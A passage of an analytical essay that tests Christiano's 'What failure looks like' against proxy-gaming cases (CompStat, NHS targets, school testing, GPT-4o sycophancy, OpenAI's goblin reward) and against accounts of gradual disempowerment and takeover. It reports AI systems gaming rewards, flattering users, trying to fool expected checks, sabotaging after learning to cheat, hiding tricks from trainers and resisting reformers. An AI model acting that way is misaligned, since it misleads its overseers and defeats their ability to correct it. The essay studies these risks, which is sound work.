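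Nobody had gamed the software, and it would have passed a check of how accurately it predicted costs. Outside researchers noticed the bias because a hospital's records gave them a second measure, the patients' actual illnesses. As a first step toward a repair, the manufacturer soon worked with them to test a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which removed 84 percent of the bias by the researchers' measure. The programme had probably been helping people, since those it picked were sicker than average, but in many cases they were the wrong people.

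Optimisation was more direct in OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, including, in one widely shared example, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company thinks the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

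Before the release, automated tests looked good and a small trial showed that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. Users complained publicly within a couple of days, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after about four days. This is about as fast as correction gets, and it was easy because the previous version was still available. Users can also resist repairs that are supposed to help them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users missed it that the company brought it back for paying subscribers.

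OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault that took much longer to fix. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often. A safety researcher had noticed a few cases and asked for a count, but the results didn't look alarming. Use of the word rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced two thirds of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5 percent of all responses.

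The personality had its own reward in training, meant to encourage a playful style. In about three quarters of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The habit then spread to answers given with the personality switched off, probably partly because later models were trained on the model's own writing. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

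Users lost almost nothing, and some were charmed. The case is useful because the problem should have been easy to solve. The symptom was a single odd word that anyone could count, the company had full access to the model, its data and its rewards, and nobody had a reason to hide the problem. Finding the cause still took about four months, and the fault reached the next model anyway. If the same reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, the company would have had no single word to search for.

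### Crime figures, waiting times and test scores

In human institutions, the people being measured understand the measure, and their careers depend on it. Christiano's example of police who hide their failures has a close precedent in New York. From 1994, the city's police department used a system called CompStat, in which precinct commanders had to answer for their latest crime figures at regular meetings with the department's leaders. The department wanted to reduce crime, but it measured reported crime, mainly seven serious offences.

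Some commanders found ways to lower the figures directly. Theft of goods worth more than $1,000 counted as a serious offence, so officers looked up cheaper prices online and recorded a lower value. Others discouraged victims from filing a report. In a survey by the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman, made public in 2010, more than 100 retired senior officers said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports. Adrian Schoolcraft, a Brooklyn officer, secretly recorded his superiors and brought his complaints to the department's investigators. A few weeks later, police took him from his home to a psychiatric ward, where he spent six days.

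In 2013, nearly two decades after the New York Police Department began CompStat, a committee of former federal prosecutors concluded that misclassification could have had an appreciable effect on some crime rates. The department had its own auditors throughout that period.

Yet crime really did fall. In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared the police figures with sources the police didn't control, such as the health department's count of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found much the same steep decline. It is unclear how much of the decline CompStat caused, because crime also fell in cities without it. The crime figures also left out some of the harm. Pressure on officers to produce activity that could be counted contributed to nearly 686,000 street stops in 2011, mostly of young Black and Latino men. After a judge ruled in 2013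 that the practice was unconstitutional, stops fell by more than 90% from that peak, and crime kept falling.

English hospitals had a similar experience in the early 2000s. The government set maximum waiting times, published ratings of every hospital and put managers' jobs at risk if they missed the main targets. One target was for nearly all emergency patients to spend no more than four hours in the department. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share who spent longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004.

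Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within the target time, because waiting time was measured from when patients entered the building. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new appointments by postponing follow-up visits, which didn't count toward it. At least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result. Economic models of incentives predict this kind of neglect when a measure covers only part of a job.

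National auditors found altered waiting lists as early as 2001, but checks on the figures remained patchy. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had met the four-hour limit, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said it had been met. People's memory for times is unreliable, so the true figure may lie between the two. Waits had been long before the target, so even 77 percent doesn't show that it failed. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) found that waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland, which had no comparable system of sanctions at the time. They found no sign that patients' health on leaving hospital suffered.

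That average can hide disastrous individual cases. At Stafford Hospital, between 2005 and 2009, patients went without food, water and basic hygiene while the board concentrated on its finances and targets. The measures it was watching gave no adequate warning. Relatives campaigned for an investigation, and high death rates eventually prompted one.

School testing gives the clearest comparison, because the United States has a second test that teachers have little reason to prepare for. The National Assessment of Educational Progress samples pupils across the country and has no consequences for individual schools. Kentucky rewarded schools for results on its own test, and fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, but the state's scores on the national assessment didn't rise.

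The 2002 No Child Left Behind Act extended this kind of pressure nationwide. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used the national assessment to judge the law and found a real gain in fourth-grade mathematics (about 0.23 standard deviations) but none in reading. The same pressure also led to fraud in Atlanta, where teachers corrected pupils' answer sheets after the test. Local journalists questioned some implausible gains in 2008, and in 2011 state investigators named 178 educators. Congress replaced the law in 2015 but kept the annual tests.

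Clarke thought cases like CompStat came to light because human institutions are somewhat transparent, and he worried that AI systems would be more opaque. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that researchers can inspect an AI system more easily than a human brain, so replacing individual staff with AI wouldn't make an institution harder to understand. He agreed that replacing a whole institution with one system probably would. A second commenter pointed out that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page but can't do the same with Facebook's feed.

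The experience with X supports the commenter's view, at least for outsiders. The company has published about 615,000 lines of its recommendation code, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depends on a model, list or setting that the release leaves out. The missing parts include most of what decides how posts are filtered and ranked. Outsiders' lack of access is partly the company's choice, since its own engineers can see those parts. OpenAI's staff, who had inside access, traced the goblins to their source. Insiders in New York and Stafford also had access, but it took a whistleblower, a survey of retired officers and a group of bereaved relatives to get the problems taken seriously.

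### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

One critic of *What failure looks like* was more optimistic about the historical record. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. According to the critic, people tried the method on everything and stopped using it where it gave ridiculous answers, although they could have worried that the new computers would optimise whatever they could count and that everyone would forget about love, honour and justice. For example, when Dantzig used the method to plan his own diet, it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. In the critic's telling, he went back to common sense after several more failures.

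*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) gives a fuller version. In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day, and as a proxy for fullness he used the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. His data listed vinegar as having no water, so the computer treated it as very filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and ran the program again.

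The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water, spat it out and set a limit of three a day. The computer then chose two pounds of bran. After he limited bran, it chose two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then said she had seen some good ideas in the menus and would put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

The story partly supports the critic, because nobody was harmed and the computer's suggestions turned out to be useful. It also closely resembles the failed repairs in the training experiments. After each new limit, the program found another exploit, and this ended only when Anne, who knew what a dinner should look like, took over. She could do that because the program only gave advice. A ranked feed has no such check, because it serves billions of selections that nobody reviews first.

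The main reply to the critic is that the vinegar error was easy to spot. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out that a badly flawed answer may be harder to notice. Dantzig's essay gives an example from the economist George Stigler, who had worked on an earlier diet problem and warned that the vitamin C in an apple can vary tenfold with the variety. A menu that relied on the wrong apples would look healthy and taste fine, but it could leave someone short of vitamin C for months before anyone asked why.

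This reply fits the cases fairly well. GPT-4o's flattery was absurd, and users caught it in days. But a list of patients with high predicted costs looks like a list of sick people, and a hospital that reports 96 percent looks like a good hospital, and these failures lasted for years. The known cases also make detection look better than it is, because they exclude plausible-looking failures that nobody has found.

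Still, the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. In New York, in English hospitals and in American mathematics lessons, people gamed the measure and the goal improved anyway, though by less than the official figures suggested or while something else got worse. That differs greatly from Christiano's scenario, in which the goal eventually loses out to the measure. The precedents suggest that a society can tolerate a good deal of gaming when it has some independent way to check how things are going.

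All of these cases had a second check that the people under pressure couldn't easily interfere with, such as an insurer's records, a survey of patients or a test that nobody taught to. A precinct commander can record a lower price for a stolen bicycle, but he can't change how many drivers in Brooklyn file insurance claims for stolen cars. OpenAI's agents were less restricted, and tried to fool the second check they expected.

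## How many small failures could become a permanent loss of control

Outsiders eventually exposed much of the gaming in New York's police force and England's hospitals, and some repairs followed. If Claim 4 is right that the loss of influence becomes permanent, such repairs will one day stop working. But people can lose their influence for a long time and still get it back. Poland's neighbours divided up what was left of it in 1795, and it became independent again in 1918.

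The evidence that a loss of control would be permanent consists of scenarios and historical comparisons, and both are weak. A scenario can show that a path to lock-in makes sense, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true, even though it sounds more convincing. Historical cases are few, and writers tend to pick the ones that fit. Clarke spent about 70 hours on his analysis of lock-in and talked to about ten people. He wrote that he could imagine changing his mind completely if he knew more about takeoff speed or about how general AI systems will be.

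### A police force judged by complaints

Clarke describes five mechanisms that could lead to lock-in: collective action problems, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity, dependence and opposition. To see how they might work together, suppose a city judges its police chief by the number of complaints. It installs an AI system that assigns patrols and handles complaints, and complaints fall from 1,000 a year to 400. Half of the fall comes from better policing, and the rest from people who give up because the complaint form has become so long.

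The chief notices the form and would like to shorten it. But nearby cities use the same software, and their chiefs would look better than she does as soon as her figures rose. She would accept a rule that applied to everyone, but going first is too risky for her. Clarke's real example of this collective action problem is predictive policing software that is biased against people of colour. A department that stopped using it would probably report more crime, which would hurt its chief's career. Rohin Shah doubted the example, because a city with more crime, higher costs and only human bias might not be better off. Clarke conceded the point but added that keeping the software could make similar systems harder to remove later.

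The company that sells the system and the mayor who bought it both benefit from the low complaint numbers, so they lobby the city's oversight board to judge the system by them. Clarke compares this regulatory capture to the lobbying by Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

Reformers can point to some bad cases and a feeling that something is wrong, while the mayor can point to a 60 percent fall in complaints, half of which is real. Clarke observes that it is easier to argue for things that have clear numbers attached. *Memetic Capture* (2026) suggests that the problem could be even harder to recognize, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge that culture. If residents came to think of complaining about the police as rude, they wouldn't feel any loss when it became harder, so the failure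 would be very difficult to detect by asking them. But preferences also change when a culture improves, so a change in preferences isn't enough to show that the culture has become worse.

Ten years later, the officers who used to investigate complaints have retired, and the city has closed the course that trained their successors. Switching off the system would also leave nobody to assign patrols. Clarke compares this dependence to our dependence on electricity. If research showed that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid or refute the research, but they would be very unlikely to give it up. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which institutions treat human judgment as an unwelcome delay and delegate more to AI, and people lose the ability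 to do the work and can then no longer contest the results. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this kind of loop formally, with a person's reliance on an AI adviser changing over time. Researchers can use the model to study whether restricting an AI to giving advice is enough to keep people in control.

Lost skills can often be recovered, though. The city could hire investigators from elsewhere and reopen its course within a few years. Dependence becomes permanent only if nobody anywhere has kept the skill, or if society can't survive long enough to relearn it.

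Finally, a reformer wins the election and orders a shorter form. This change would lower the system's score, so the system could now oppose her. If it only tries to keep current complaints down, it might use small tricks, such as Clarke's example of giving better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide the reformers' attention among other issues, cut funding for research on better measures, or undermine the movement's leaders.

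Collective action problems, lobbying and ambiguity can delay a repair for a long time, but dependence and opposition could make it impossible. Shah also saw those two as the main reasons to expect lock-in. Even they don't seem enough for lock-in within a single police force, because a reformer can get help from courts, the national government and other cities. Lock-in would require those institutions to fail in similar ways at around the same time.

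### New Zealand, farming and the climate

Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there, but by 1872 the British had substantial influence over its future. Each tribe had good reasons to trade land for guns and metal tools, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. But collectively, the tribes did badly from the trade. In 1848 alone, by Clarke's figures, the British bought over 30 percent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and fought the Māori.

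The early gains and the competition between tribes fit Christiano's story well. But the British were a rival people with their own interests and an empire behind them, while the AI systems in that story start out pursuing measures that people set. The British also created some of the ambiguity, because the English version of the treaty gave the Crown sovereignty while the Māori version used a weaker term. Because it ended in war, the Māori case is a better precedent for influence-seeking than for a slow failure of proxies.

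The spread of farming lasted much longer. Farming could support larger populations than foraging, and farmers displaced foragers even though early farming brought more epidemics and harder physical work. Researchers disagree about how much it worsened health overall. After a few generations, communities had too many people to feed by foraging and had probably lost some of the skills it required. Competition and dependence can therefore preserve a worse way of life for thousands of years. However, no opponent kept early farmers from changing course, and their descendants eventually became far richer than any forager.

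Climate change illustrates the mechanisms that cause delay. Power companies gained from burning fossil fuels, five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 onwards, and scientists didn't reach a consensus that humans were responsible until the 1990s. Much of the damage is irreversible, but that is because of the physics of the climate. People can still cut emissions, so climate change isn't a case of lost control.

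Clarke chose all three cases because his mechanisms had operated in them, and he left the search for counterexamples to later work. One good candidate is the ozone layer. Chemical companies had reasons to resist limits on the gases that damaged it, and the early science was uncertain, but governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Replacing those gases was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, which suggests that the cost of the repair matters more than the number of obstacles. AI systems that ran most of the economy would be extremely expensive to replace, and Clarke notes that such an economy would be the first in history that could function without most people's work.

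### Four possible end states

Permanent loss of control could lead to very different futures. Clarke lists four.

- *Much worse than today:* people become so weak compared with AI systems that they slowly die out, as many insects have done alongside humans.
- *Worse than today:* AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
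- *Better than today:* human values are one influence among many, and people get to use about 1 percent of the resources that space could provide.
- *Much better than today:* people correct the proxies along the way and live fairly worthwhile lives, but they still don't use everything that space could provide.

Clarke thinks Christiano had the 1 percent future in mind, but doesn't see why it would be the most likely. A commenter argued that it isn't stable, because if a powerful system optimises almost any simple measure hard enough, the best score comes from a world with no people in it, though getting there could take decades. Clarke also mentions a milder precedent, the pressure on academics to publish, which distorts research but may still be better than the alternatives.

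The 1 percent future in Christiano's story counts as a catastrophe only in comparison with what people could have had, so someone who compares it only with the present could accept the whole story and still be satisfied with the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that any attempt to assess lost influence involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

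### Wrong feedback and wrong lessons

The failure in the police example could have causes other than the complaint count, which seems the obvious one. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 review by Kenton and colleagues, separates the technical cause of a catastrophe from the way that cause leads to harm.

One technical cause is specification gaming, where developers reward the wrong behaviour. For example, they might reward the police system whenever complaints fall, even if they fell because it lost the forms. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, developers might reward only good policing, but in the training examples good policing always reduces complaints. The system might then learn to reduce complaints, and hide the complaint form when a city puts it in charge of the website.

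Harm can come either from a system seeking power that its designers never meant it to have, or from many systems that society depends on interacting in ways that nobody can easily stop. The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* classifies the first half of Christiano's post as specification gaming that does harm through such interactions. Most of the other accounts it covers involve power-seeking, which DeepMind's researchers agreed was the most likely path if a catastrophe happens. They expected the technical cause to be a mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, with slightly more weight on goal misgeneralisation.

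This is only weak evidence that the proxy isn't the core of the problem. The researchers acknowledged that they had done little analysis of interactions between systems. They also assessed a version of Christiano's first scenario without power-seeking, although his later comments suggest he had imagined some. Their main objection to that version is still a good one. People may be able to keep finding acceptable proxies, especially with help from AI, if no system is working against them.

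Accounts based on acquired goals explain why a system might work against people. In Ngo's version, as the review summarises it, training on many tasks reinforces whatever helps in most of them. That includes values developers want, such as honesty, but also tricks such as appearing productive, and useful strategies such as gaining resources. Once a system understands how developers train and test it, it can hide the tricks and strategies they would punish.

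Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, compares the developer to a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther studies it carefully because he wants to obey. Blaise Pascal doesn't care about the Bible but behaves well to avoid hell. God couldn't tell them apart by watching them in church, and Hubinger argues that training is most likely to produce a model like Pascal. If he is right, a better measure of behaviour won't solve the problem, because such a model will do well on that measure too. An objection in the review is that his argument depends on many specific assumptions about how training proceeds.

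### Automated firms in competition

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes how people could lose control without any single system being the cause. In his scenario, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mainly with one another and replace their remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages. Critch calls this network the production web.

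Goods become very cheap, so courts that judge companies by how well they treat consumers see no harm. Boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

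Critch tells the story three times. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, the banks automate and countries with strict rules fall behind. All three end the same way because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who does what. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and he catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading him alone. Similarly, Critch thinks fixing one company or one AI system would achieve little while the competition continued. The identical endings illustrate this idea but don't test it, since Critch wrote all three.

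In the discussion of the post, Christiano asked what happens to the shareholders' interests. He argued that a company whose AI really served its owners could compete just as hard and then give them the profits, and that its automated chief executive could warn the board about where things were heading. Critch answered that the board members would already have told the chief executive to consult them less, because consultation slowed the company down. The chief executive would obey, and its decisions would drift a little further from what the board would have chosen. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but they would fail to agree on how.

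Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company gives up by respecting human values. Christiano thought it gives up very little. Critch agreed about the long run but expected ruthless firms to gain a decisive lead early on. It should be possible to measure at least part of that advantage by comparing automated firms that consult people at different rates.

### Institutions that no longer need people

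Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI system does what its operators ask. Kulveit summarizes the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* by saying that institutions serve people largely because they need people.

People influence society explicitly when they vote or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have by being useful may be more important, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The police force in the example has to recruit officers from the population, so it can't treat people too badly, and officers can refuse an order to break up a peaceful protest.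 An automated force would lack both restraints, however well its machines followed instructions.

States that live mainly on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to respond less to what citizens want. However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens.

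Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their taxes. The economy, culture and government could fail together in this way, whereas the police example lacked this kind of combined failure.

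Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions flourish in some ways but who have little influence over the states they live in.

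*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines a much smaller version of the problem, where an AI assistant helps one person and a bystander loses influence. It measures *empowerment*, roughly how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. If the assistant controls the door to a room, the bystander may still be able to get in, but only when the assistant opens it. Measuring only whether she can reach the room would miss her loss. So an assistant can serve its user well and still disempower someone else, although in this case the user gains influence.

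### Who would be left with power

Tom Davidson's objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* starts from this last point. If AI systems take over all work but earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can use AI to invest it and pay for whatever culture they prefer. Most people may lose their influence, but a small group of owners and officials would gain it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

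Davidson also asks how the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. These leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. A gradual process would also give people time to respond, and they could have millions of AI systems work on alignment. He therefore expects AI to end up either well aligned or badly misaligned, and doubts that the moderate misalignment this scenario needs would last.

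Kulveit replied that ownership on paper doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has very little say in how it collects taxes or how the government spends them. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. And culture shapes what rich people want, so their money wouldn't protect them from being persuaded to hand over power. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produce the culture.

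A commenter objected to the monarchy example because English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and its allies later overthrew James II. That looks more like a violent takeover, followed by concessions from kings who had learned from it.

Davidson's argument against the claim that *everyone* would lose power is convincing, at least if AI systems are honest and obey their owners. It answers claim 4 less well, because most people would have as much trouble taking their influence back from a few thousand owners as from machines. Davidson accepts that competition and cultural change could concentrate power this way without anyone trying to seize it.

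Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out resistance and most other things that could slow the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and film and television writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform global loss of control less likely.

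Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress it. Jedlička says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so they are also poor evidence that resistance works. His main conclusion is that some of the most serious disruption could come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, and not only from the technology itself.

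*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for correction to work. If institutions serve people less well than that, people have less influence to lose than the argument suggests, but they also have weaker tools for protecting it.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

These accounts can all be partly true, but they predict different results when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

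| Account | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Faulty proxies (Christiano) | A better measure reduces the harm, even with the same model and the same competition |
| Acquired goals (Ngo, Hubinger) | A model trained on a good measure still misbehaves, especially when it thinks nobody can check |
| Competition (Critch) | Harm rises with the number of rivals, whichever models they use, and falls when they make a binding agreement |
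| Institutions that don't need people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions serve people worse as they need them less, even when their AI systems follow instructions and competition stays the same |

Developers can already test the first two accounts. The browser test that improved Qwen's web pages supports the proxy account, while the sabotage that Anthropic's model attempted after learning to cheat on coding tests is closer to the acquired-goal account. The July attack on Hugging Face fits both, since the agents were mostly pursuing a score but also broke rules they understood.

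Testing the other two explanations would require data on whole organisations. Researchers could compare cities that buy the same police software but keep different numbers of officers. If residents fare worse where fewer officers remain, even though the software follows the same rules, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' explanation. If residents fare worse mainly where cities compete for the same funding, that would favour Critch's.

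*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier sign to look for. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams won business from people working without AI, while their work increasingly departed from the values those people would have expressed, influence would be shifting even though humans still held the jobs. To detect this shift, researchers would need to compare the two groups' decisions as well as their productivity, which is the main source of pressure to adopt AI.

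A faulty proxy can explain how the harm in Christiano's scenario begins, but not why people couldn't replace the proxy later. Explaining that requires competition, dependence or systems that resist correction. The argument that the loss of control would be permanent is therefore weaker than the argument that specification gaming happens, which researchers have observed many times.

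## Whether the failure would be slow

The slow half of Christiano's scenario needs a period in which AI runs much of society but people can still change course, because lobbying, dependence and lost skills take years to build up. A city that has used new police software for only a week, for example, can still go back to doing the work by hand. *What failure looks like* doesn't say how long that period lasts. Christiano wrote only that fast progress makes the problems worse and that he would be scared even with several years to deal with them. The post and the comments under it describe the conditions for a slow decline, and by the end of 2026 there was some evidence on each.

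### What a slow failure requires

The failure would be slow only if many institutions were using AI before any single system became overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano assumed "reasonably broad deployment" and thought it less likely the faster AI progresses. If one laboratory's AI gets far ahead of everything in public use, the same basic failures happen inside the laboratory, and the police forces and legislatures in his scenario don't have time to decay.

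Wide use also slows a failure because people learn from one another's mistakes. Donald Hobson, one of the commenters, imagined a city that lets an AI system control its traffic lights and rewards it for reducing jams. The system sends drivers round in circles, because a car that keeps moving doesn't count as part of a jam. Hobson expected many such failures, real and simulated, to teach people how these systems go wrong, and he expected distrust to slow adoption. He doubted that the result would be much worse than modern capitalism, but he thought a superintelligence could arrive at any time and make this process irrelevant.

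Even with gradual progress, AI might not stay divided among many separate systems. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that companies stay separate partly because very large groups of people are hard to coordinate. AI systems could copy themselves or merge their goals, so a country that let its automated companies combine might outcompete other countries and end up with one system running its economy. Christiano agreed that this could make his scenario worse.

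A slow failure also has to look acceptable from day to day. If AI systems often injured people, there would be no slow decline, because the public would stop using them or a disaster would come early. Christiano thought developers could prevent the obvious harms fairly simply, by rewarding a system for actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. This method would still miss failures that look fine on video.

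For the failure to be slow, the systems must seek a high score rather than power for its own sake. A system that wants power may act suddenly once it can win, as in the second half of the post. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might take more computation than just doing the task, so training that favours reasoning that uses less computation could partly suppress it.

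This condition fits awkwardly with the rest of the scenario, because Christiano called misaligned power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in" in a later clarification, which another commenter quotes. The loss of control therefore probably becomes permanent only once systems seek power, which is also when it stops being slow. It can still be slow at first and permanent later if systems start seeking power only after society has come to depend on them.

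Failures must also be recoverable and must not all come at once. Ngo doubted that AI systems would bring about a general collapse, because those with the most influence would have the most to lose. He wrote that the world's leaders could all launch coups at the same moment, but nobody expects them to. Wei Dai answered that this kind of thing can happen without much coordination, as in China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves in the same period. He thought today's leaders hold back mainly because a coup wouldn't get them anything they want. Ngo thought it would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies to cause a catastrophe together, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. When Ngo later reread the post, he complained that it doesn't distinguish between recoverable and unrecoverable shocks, and he became less confident in that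 half of the story.

Finally, AI's abilities have to grow slowly compared with how quickly people can correct problems. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months. It would grow by about 60 percent in the four months or so that OpenAI needed to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Outside researchers audited Twitter's ranked feed seven years after its launch, and in that time the length would double fourteen times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. A regulator without full access to a system can therefore have no hope of keeping up with a rate of progress that is manageable for engineers who have it.

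People can also get faster at correcting problems. Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to avoid the first half of the scenario by default, because they could use more capable AI to improve their own reasoning. To him, the post seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay about as good as it is now.

### Carl Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, who has long worked on AI risk, thought the post misled readers about how the story ends. A Vox article had described the first half as a scenario in which people become irrelevant but survive. Shulman expected that every army that mattered would be automated by then, and that AI systems with badly chosen goals would end up controlling them. He thought people couldn't regain their position after that, even if they were united.

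Christiano agreed that robot armies matter in Part II. He didn't see them as a short-term concern in Part I, because the videos still look fine even after things have gone wrong, and the real problem is facts too complicated for people to understand. But he conceded that people would quickly become less able to steer society, because he expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosion in the pace of progress. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote. It describes the last period in which people could have prevented the outcome, and that period might seem brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, he wasn't sure anyone would care what happened in 2048 and 2049. When Shulman pressed him, he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year.

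Christiano wrote about the earlier period anyway because he thought people could still make a difference then. He also worried that a story about killer robots would make alignment look easy, since training a system not to kill people is a much smaller problem than giving it the right goals. Still, the concession changes claim 5 considerably. Most readers would take "slow-rolling catastrophe" to mean decades, but on Christiano's account the worst of it might take only a few years.

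Shulman also questioned the videos. Christiano had once described how a system rewarded for good-looking video could tamper with the camera, which is often easier than improving what the camera films. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering pass through stages that show hints of it, and that a weaker AI could spot these hints and give a low reward. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but late. It also works only if developers use the weaker AI, and OpenAI wasn't using its automatic reviewer when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

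Part of the disagreement was about how likely failure is. Christiano thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the failures he imagined were near misses, in which developers had solved enough of the problem to avoid the grossest harms. Someone who thinks failure is likely has less reason to expect it to be mild.

Shulman then argued more generally that the states in between are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as feeds that manipulate people for clicks. If they have lost the power to undo such harms, they will go on to lose almost all control over the future. Davidson's later doubt about moderate misalignment is similar. Shulman did allow that a mixed outcome could last if some countries lost control to their AI systems before others solved the problem.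 For example, AI systems might run the United States and China while Japan's assistants and robot army still obeyed people.

The commenter SoerenMind agreed about the extremes but questioned the hopeful case, arguing that a partly aligned system asked to solve alignment may aim at the wrong thing in that task too. The plan works if people can check the system's solutions, but then supervising it would have been relatively easy anyway. SoerenMind thought this was possible but worried more about cases where it isn't true.

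The repair experiments suggest that the hopeful outcome is possible, at least for goals that people can check. The Qwen Team used an AI reviewer to keep finding new shortcuts, and as a result its model solved more problems without using them. Nobody has shown this for goals that people can't check. An unstable state can also last. New York's police gamed their figures for nearly two decades while crime fell, and the city ended up at neither extreme. Shulman's argument is more convincing for systems that can improve themselves or their successors within months, because they would leave much less time between the two extremes.

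Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, thought the slow part had already begun. In 2019 he asked whether the post described a future catastrophe or current events. He thought society was losing its ability to pursue anything it couldn't measure quickly, and that machine learning had made an old problem much worse. If he was right, the whole decline could be long even if the part that AI dominates is short. But the record of schools, hospitals and police forces doesn't show that people have lost the ability to recover from such a decline.

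### Warning shots and slow adoption

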